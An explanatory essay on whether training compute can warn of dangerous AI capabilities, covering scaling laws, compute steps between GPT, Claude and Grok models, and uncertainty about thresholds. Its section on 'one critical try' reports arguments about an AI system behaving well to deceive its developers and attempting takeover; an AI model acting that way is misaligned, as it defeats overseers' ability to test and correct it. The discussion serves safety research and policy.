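# Can training compute give fine-grained warning of dangerous AI capabilities?

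## What training compute is and why the size of a step matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For more than a decade, the leading AI developers have increased training compute by large factors, and their models have become more capable. Governments and companies therefore use it as an early, rough sign of how capable and dangerous a new model may be. The precision of this warning depends on how much compute increases from one model to the next, and on how well anyone knows the amount at which the danger begins.

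### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, software runs data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Every adjustment takes operations, so the total number of operations rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data. A single NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

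Training runs in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text. Later stages include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. People disagree about which stages to count toward training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length before they answer, so counting only pretraining now misses more. A recital of the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of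 synthetic training data. For early warning, this wider count seems better, because abilities gained late in training can be just as dangerous as those gained early.

Even a complete count of operations misses continuing improvements in training methods and data, which let a new model match an old one with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a developer uses four times as many operations as for its previous model, and better methods make each operation three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure. The effect of a better method has to be estimated, and it may differ from one task to the next. Improvements made after pretraining add a further complication,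 since Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise a model's abilities as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

### Why growth comes in factors

Researchers talk about compute in multiples because of an empirical regularity called a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. The error in question is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does at its training task, such as predicting the next word. In its simplest form the law is a power law:

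L(C) = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from past runs. (Many versions add a constant for the error that no amount of training removes.) Multiplying C by ten reduces the loss by the same proportion from any starting point. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%. An increase from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP would have this effect, and so would one from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the second takes a hundred times as many extra operations.

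Amounts, by contrast, mean little on their own. An extra 10²⁴ FLOP doubles the compute of a model at 10²⁴ and adds one percent to a model at 10²⁶. So the natural scale is logarithmic, with equal distances for equal factors. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. Heim and Koessler put the growth in the compute of notable training runs at roughly fourfold a year since 2010, on data to the end of 2023, which is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. (That is a trend across the whole field; the step from one frontier model to the next is a separate measurement.)

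### What the count can indicate

Safety depends on whether a model reaches a capability threshold, rather than on its loss. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe capability thresholds as levels that a developer sets in advance and at which it must add safety measures. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, list abilities that would qualify, including enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons, and evading human control.

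Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three correlations: compute with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The scaling laws cover only the first, and the other two are looser. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and on others performance has seemed to jump while loss fell smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how good society's defences are. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

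Training compute is appealing as a warning sign because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, from the planned design and quantity of data. Runs are expensive, so developers have good reason to calculate it carefully. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no rigorous method could reliably determine beforehand whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Forecasters can extrapolate from its long record of growth.

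Legislators adopted training compute as a measure for much the same reasons. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to notify the government and share the results of adversarial safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No one has found that models become dangerous at either threshold. The two thresholds triggered different duties, but the tenfold difference between them suggests how coarse a measure compute is. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an initial filter to pick out the models worth examining closely,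 and capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Once a few models have been through those tests, regulators can use compute for somewhat more than filtering. Anderljung and colleagues reason that if tests have shown that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, any model expected to perform worse should lack them too. Regulators can therefore concentrate on models expected to perform better than those that have passed.

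The expectation that a model with less compute and less data will "perform worse" can fail, as the same paper points out, because the model may have a newer algorithm or a better dataset. Regulators would need detailed and commercially sensitive information to tell a trivial difference from a risky one. This is a strong reason to compare models in effective compute where possible. A safe model at 10²⁵ FLOP is good evidence about a similar model at 10²⁴, but much weaker evidence about one at 10²⁶. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety standards should prevent large jumps in capability between models. In their proposal, a standard could define such a jump as a multiple of the compute of the most compute-intensive model known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms, but choosing the multiple is the hard part.

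### One critical try

How much a jump in training compute matters depends on what people can learn from models trained with less, which people have long and bitterly disagreed about. Much of the disagreement is about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at all cognitive tasks.

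Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the pessimistic case in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". "We need to get alignment right on the 'first critical try'", he wrote, meaning the first time that people operate a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He grants that weaker systems will provide all sorts of information before then. But beyond that point "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors", and he expects many of the worst problems to appear only there. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which he says a weak system will not do. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, he argues, around half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would appear only after it.

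OpenAI used to hold a partly similar view. Its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to come as a "discontinuous moment", and so at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as "one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". It thinks the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", so it releases models in succession and studies what happens, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

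The post drew immediate criticism. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* asked what "continuous" meant. That is a fair question, and measuring the steps in training compute makes it more specific. Each model in a series can improve on the one before it even if training compute grows tenfold between them.

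There is evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, which failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company counts the episode in favour of iterative deployment, and to a degree it is. But learning this way was acceptable because the failures were recoverable, and the tests that were supposed to find them first had not done so.

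In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith argues that as AI systems become more capable, developers can still learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe, for instance by catching a system attempting to take over. People sometimes get a complex thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, generally by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith recognises that a core part of the worry about AI is that no such settings will be available.

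Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers with the example of NASA's Mars Observer. Its engineers could draw on earlier missions and test its parts on Earth, but contact was lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months of weightless flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough, because none had been quite like this one. In the discussion below the post, a reader quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had replied to the 2022 essay that people could "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Another reader says the whole dispute is a quantitative one about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over.

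How much a developer can learn about the next model from the current one presumably depends on the gap in effective compute between them. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and the developer doesn't know this. If each model has twice the effective compute of the last, the final model below the threshold has at least half of what the capability requires. The developer may well see it complete parts of the dangerous task, or all of it with some human help. If each model has ten times the effective compute of the last, the final model below the threshold may have barely more than a tenth of what the capability requires, and the developer may see little sign of the danger.

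How much the size of a step matters, though, depends on how uncertain the developer is about where the threshold lies. A developer that knew exactly where it was could stop just short of it, however large its usual steps. A developer that can place the threshold only within a factor of 100 has to proceed carefully across that whole range. It would cross the range in two tenfold steps or about seven doublings, with a chance to test and reconsider after each step.

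Small steps would not address every concern in "AGI Ruin". If deception benefits a system only once it can get away with it, a model just below that point might look perfectly well-behaved, and so might its successor. The case for learning from near-threshold systems is stronger for abilities that develop gradually and that a test can grade, such as giving competent help with laboratory work. For those abilities, much depends on whether any system stays just below the threshold long enough for someone to examine it.

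Training compute can be plotted on a scale marked in factors of ten, with 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ at equal distances. The threshold for a dangerous capability lies somewhere on this scale, but it can only be estimated as a range, which may include more than one of these marks. Compute increases in jumps from one model to the next, and a developer can see where a new model stands relative to the threshold only after training it.

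## How large the compute steps between frontier models have been

Since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, but the steps between particular models have ranged from a factor of several hundred to less than one. Developers of closed models rarely publish their compute figures, so most outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. If a developer reveals a model's parameter count and dataset size, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch can calculate the compute. Otherwise it often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard benchmarks. It labels each estimate high-precision, low-precision or speculative.

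### Estimates for individual models

The table below covers OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok models. Three of the figures come from outside the labelled list. The GPT-3 figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI study of growth trends, and the Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The GPT-2 figure follows from Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training run.

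| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence label | Step from previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10²¹ | none | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | none | about 300× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | 70× |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | 3× |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure, very likely below GPT-4.5 | none | below 1× |
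| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | 2.3× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | 0.9× |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 4.4× |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | high-precision | – |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high-precision | 15× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | none | 1.1× |
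| Closed frontier models of 2026 | 2026 | undisclosed | none | unknown |

Opus is Anthropic's larger model and Sonnet its medium-sized one, so the Claude rows mix two product lines. Training compute grew about ninefold from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.

These figures are rough. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little evidence beyond comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It estimated that the run took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Epoch AI also tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, estimating each model's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

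A step is a ratio of two compute estimates, so it can be further off than either estimate. If the two errors are independent and each is typically a factor of 2.2, the ratio will typically be off by a factor of about three. Errors that push both estimates the same way would partly cancel. The 2.3-fold step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on two estimates from benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have used no more training compute than Claude 3 Opus.

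Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute can vary widely with the method. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and the run at 90 to 165 days. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips sustained 40% of that, a common assumption, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the figure in the table. GPT-4.5 would then have used 6 to 27 times as much compute as GPT-4, although the extremes are unlikely, since each requires both the chip count and the duration to be at the edge of its range. The hardware estimate is probably the better one, because Epoch AI says it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and duration than about its total FLOP.

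### Steps, records and yearly growth

Figures of 100×, 9× and 5× all circulate as "the" growth in frontier compute, and all can be right, because they measure different things.

The largest step is between one company's successive flagships. OpenAI has historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This step is the relevant one for a developer that wants to use its last flagship to learn about its next. The gap is smaller if the developer has trained models in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP). On the benchmark-based figures, no step from GPT-4 through those two models to GPT-4.5 is larger than 1.8-fold.

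Compute steps can also be measured from one record-holder to the next, whichever companies trained them. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. Grok-3 raised the record about ninefold in February 2025 and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 then raised it by perhaps 10%. These steps show how far the field is moving beyond what anyone has tried, but they depend on release dates. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024, months before Grok-3 came out, so people in the industry may have seen the ninefold jump as two smaller ones.

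Growth per year is the smoothest measure, since it averages over many models. On data to May 2024, Epoch AI found these rates:

| Group of models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | 2022–2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at any time | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
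| Ten largest language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest | 2017–2024 | 5× | 3–10× |
| Google DeepMind's largest | 2012–2024 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Meta's largest | 2015–2024 | 7× | 5–10× |

The institute summarised all this as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The post-2018 figure leaves out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's latest figure, which covers frontier language models since 2020, is 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6.

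The compute step between two models depends on the yearly growth rate and the time between them. If compute grows by a factor g each year and t years pass, the step is gᵗ. At fivefold growth, models three months apart differ by a factor of 1.5, models six months apart by 2.2, and models three years apart by 125. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and growth of 4 to 5 times a year would produce a step of roughly 50 to 90 over that time. The estimated step is 70. Long gaps between flagship models were therefore enough to produce OpenAI's hundredfold generations without unusually fast growth. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a hundredfold step every three years might be feasible, but that one every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic.

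None of these measures tracks the best-performing models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied compute by more than 50. The largest training runs in those years did not always produce the most capable models, so a regulator who watched only record-setting runs would sometimes have been looking at the wrong models.

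### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, and yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. (This is a count of the final run alone. With experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more, since OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.)

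In most language models, post-training (the stages after pretraining) had used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training compute much more productively, by training models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, but added very little to the total because post-training was such a small part of it.

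The institute estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and the saving varies by benchmark.

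Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have given OpenAI the benefit of both. But scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training tasks that people have to design and collect. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. It therefore seems to have pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although the institute is unsure how much that mattered.

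A safety rule that required new tests only when a developer exceeded its previous maximum in raw compute would not have required any for GPT-5. A rule based on effective compute would have, provided that someone had correctly estimated how much the new techniques added to it. Those techniques were only about a year old when OpenAI released GPT-5, which left little time to calibrate an estimate. The institute also notes that when a developer uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

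### Reinforcement learning as a second axis

Most of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, and the compute used for it has grown much faster than total compute. OpenAI reported that training compute increased roughly tenfold from o1 to o3, its early reasoning models. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

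A tenfold rise in a small part adds little to the total. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 2, for a total of 102. If the developer raises reinforcement learning tenfold, to 20 units, the total becomes 120, an increase of 18%. A second tenfold rise brings reinforcement learning to 200 units and the total to 300, which is a factor of 2.5. A third brings the total to 2,100, a factor of 7. In general, if reinforcement learning starts at a fraction r of pretraining compute, a tenfold rise multiplies the total by

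(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

and so the starting share decides almost everything. For OpenAI's o-series, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. A tenfold rise would increase the total by 9% at the bottom of that range, and threefold at the top.

Increasing post-training compute can make a model much more capable while adding little to its total compute. If tripling post-training compute improves a model as much as tripling pretraining compute, then the first tenfold increase in the example might improve it about as much as ten times the pretraining would, while adding only 18% to the total. That equivalence held for the first reasoning models, but it may not hold indefinitely.

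This period of gains from little extra compute should end by itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 2% of pretraining compute to twice pretraining compute in eight months, after which further increases would show up almost fully in total training compute. Epoch wrote in September 2025 that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year. If developers have reached that point, total compute may be a better guide to the next few models than it was to GPT-5.

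### From physical to effective steps

An effective compute step is the physical step multiplied by the gain in efficiency over the same period, and estimates of that gain vary. Epoch AI estimates that greater scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. If better methods account for the other third, and the shares apply on a logarithmic scale, then compute growth of 4 to 5 times a year implies efficiency growth of about 2 to 2.2 times a year. A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative example of baseline progress in which a threefold gain in efficiency and a threefold increase in compute produce a ninefold effective step. The tenfold saving from reasoning techniques is well above both efficiency figures, which suggests that efficiency sometimes improves in bursts.

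The next table applies efficiency gains of 2 and 3 times a year to some of the steps above, based on the time between releases. This assumes that each developer kept pace with the field.

| Step | Physical | Years | Effective, at 2× a year | Effective, at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 70× | 2.8 | about 480× | about 1,500× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, from benchmarks | 3× | 2.0 | about 12× | about 26× |
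| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, from hardware | 6–27× | 2.0 | about 23–105× | about 50–230× |
| Grok-2 to Grok-3 | 15× | 0.5 | about 22× | about 27× |
| One year of growth in the largest runs | 5× | 1.0 | 10× | 15× |

The disagreement about efficiency compounds with time. It changes the estimated step in effective compute by about a fifth over the six months between Grok-2 and Grok-3, and threefold over the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A developer that releases models more often therefore takes smaller effective steps and can estimate their size more accurately. If effective compute grows 10 to 15 times a year, models six months apart would differ by a factor of about 3 to 4, or roughly half an order of magnitude.

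Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as one possible sign that AI is dramatically accelerating AI research. Doubling the rate would fit two years of baseline progress into one, so the yearly step in effective compute given in Anthropic's footnote would grow from 9× to 81× (9 × 9). A company that kept to a six-month release schedule would see its usual step grow from 3× to 9×.

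### The undisclosed runs of 2026

The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their training compute, and there are no reliable public estimates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship, reports large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no compute figure. This is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. None of the short analyses published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between mid-September and mid-November 2026 estimates the compute of any new model.

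Available hardware sets a rough upper limit on the size of a training run. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of rated speed, it could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nearly five times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. You's forecast in late 2025 was that no pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. A single site now has enough chips for a run of that size, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has devoted them to one run for long enough.

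Company totals aren't a reliable guide to the size of these steps either, because the share of compute that goes to final training runs can change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute each of five leading developers uses, from research to serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, by November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Epoch AI found that final runs took only a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and GPT-5 shows that a company can shrink the final run while its total compute grows.

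Outsiders can now only extrapolate from past trends, as Epoch AI did when it projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The public record of compute steps therefore becomes thinnest for the models most likely to be near a dangerous threshold, though developers know their own figures and can still use them.

### Steps in capability

Capabilities can be measured even when compute is secret. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's generations on this measure. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Physical compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It rose less from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is a 27-fold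 increase. The gains in capability were similar, although the increases in physical compute probably differed by a factor of several.

Scores that combine many benchmarks have also risen in fairly small steps from one leading model to the next. On one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives o3 146.8, o3-pro 148.8, GPT-5 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro 150.3, so the gains between these successive leaders of 2025 were 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 points. The interval around GPT-5 Pro's score runs from 148.0 to 152.5, which includes the scores of both o3-pro and GPT-5.

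Scores rose further in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points above GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September, Epoch AI put GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, the previous leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 164, and GPT-6 Astra at 166. OpenAI gained 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, in steps of about 8, 4 and 4 between the models named here.

Scores on single tests have behaved very differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using a version of the test software with features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.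 On the standard version, which allows a fair comparison, the foundation recorded 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Astra looked much less remarkable on another broad average, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, where it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The gap between the two models varied widely across individual tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%, and that it scored 69% on business workflows, compared with Sol's 60%. Astra's work on long office tasks was better overall than Sol's, but less well presented.

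A capability threshold concerns a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so changes in individual test scores are more relevant to it than changes in an average. An index can rise by four points while performance on one of its tests barely changes and performance on another goes from failure to competence.

Some of the suddenness comes from the percentage scale, which compresses progress near 0% and 100%. One way to correct for this is to compare the odds of success, p / (1 − p). On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose 30 percentage points between March and late July, and 33 points between then and September on the standard version. Its odds rose about 86-fold in the first period and about fourfold in the second, so by this measure most of the improvement came in the first. The March score was so close to zero that a tester could easily have taken it for no ability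 at all.

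## How uncertain the location of a dangerous threshold is

No one can calculate how much compute a dangerous ability requires, though a developer can calculate how much its next model will take. Depending on the ability, estimates span anywhere from a factor of a few to thirteen orders of magnitude. Some of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how AI will develop. Vague definitions of danger add to it, as does the possibility that users will get more out of a finished model than its testers did.

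### Forecasts for transformative AI

The best-known estimate of the compute needed to reach a threshold is for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. The hard part is deciding what counts as the brain's training, which could be one childhood or the whole of evolution since the first neurons.

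Cotra gave most weight to a middle course, which imagines a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimates the cost of training it:

C = F × H × K × Pᵅ

C is the training compute. F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. According to a scaling law, a model with P parameters needs K × Pᵅ data points. H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

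She couldn't pin down H in the same way. Learning to write a plausible next word takes only a moment's feedback, but some of the abilities that evolution gave people might take years of it. She considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Since C is proportional to H, a factor of ten in doubt about H is a factor of ten in doubt about C. She therefore split the neural-network estimate into three ranges of H, and added three other anchors. Epoch AI summarises the medians and weights as follows:

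| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP (2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
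| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

(Accounts of the draft differ slightly on the weights for the short and long horizons.) The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the neural-network estimates alone span about seven. If one ignores the spread around each median, the middle of the weighted list is the medium-horizon estimate, 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra described the exact figures as "very much in flux" when she shared the draft.

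AI models have since reached the bottom of this range. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training methods had become two to three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same training would have taken between 1.6 × 10²⁸ and 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the median for the lifetime anchor. AI had not caused a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so most of the 5% probability given to that anchor should now move to larger amounts of compute.

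In 2023, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson built on her work with a model of how AI might speed up its own development. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave a median estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for the compute AGI would require with 2020 methods. He also tried a requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, which made the transition to AGI significantly faster in the model. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, he called the exact requirement "highly uncertain".

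Davidson also estimated how much notice people would get. His best guess was that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that increase would take four years. But he expected AI to speed up AI research during that time. He gave a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of AI research to all of it in less than a year, and a 30% chance that this would take less than three years.

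Revisions since then have mostly changed the dates. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, attributes most of the error in the original date to underestimating the growth of effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with the corrected rates, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

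That error also affects any threshold stated in raw operations. Suppose a system would take 10³² FLOP to train with 2020 methods. If methods had improved by 30% a year, roughly the rate the two forecasters used, it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2026. If methods had become three times as efficient each year, as the retrospective reports, it would take 1.4 × 10²⁹. These two figures for the same system differ by a factor of 150. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who is quoted in the retrospective, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress as single values rather than distributions.

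The retrospective also argues that current models rule out the shortest horizons, because they can already do tasks that take people seconds, and increasingly hours, without being AGI. This doesn't seem to follow, because Cotra's horizon is the length of the feedback in training, and a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word may still manage long tasks. If anything, the success of such models makes the short-horizon anchor seem more plausible.

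### From transformative AI to a single hazard

These enormous ranges don't apply to most of the thresholds that companies set. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network long before it could transform the economy. It wouldn't have to match the brain at everything, so much of the uncertainty about horizon length is irrelevant. Developers can also test existing models for parts of a dangerous ability, and the training compute of any model that clearly lacks the ability is a lower bound on the compute required.

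The upper end is harder to estimate. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its current model, Claude 2, sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to present a significant risk. Anthropic wrote that it was "unclear how much scale-up would be required" for models to present such a risk, and saw a real chance that the next generation would.

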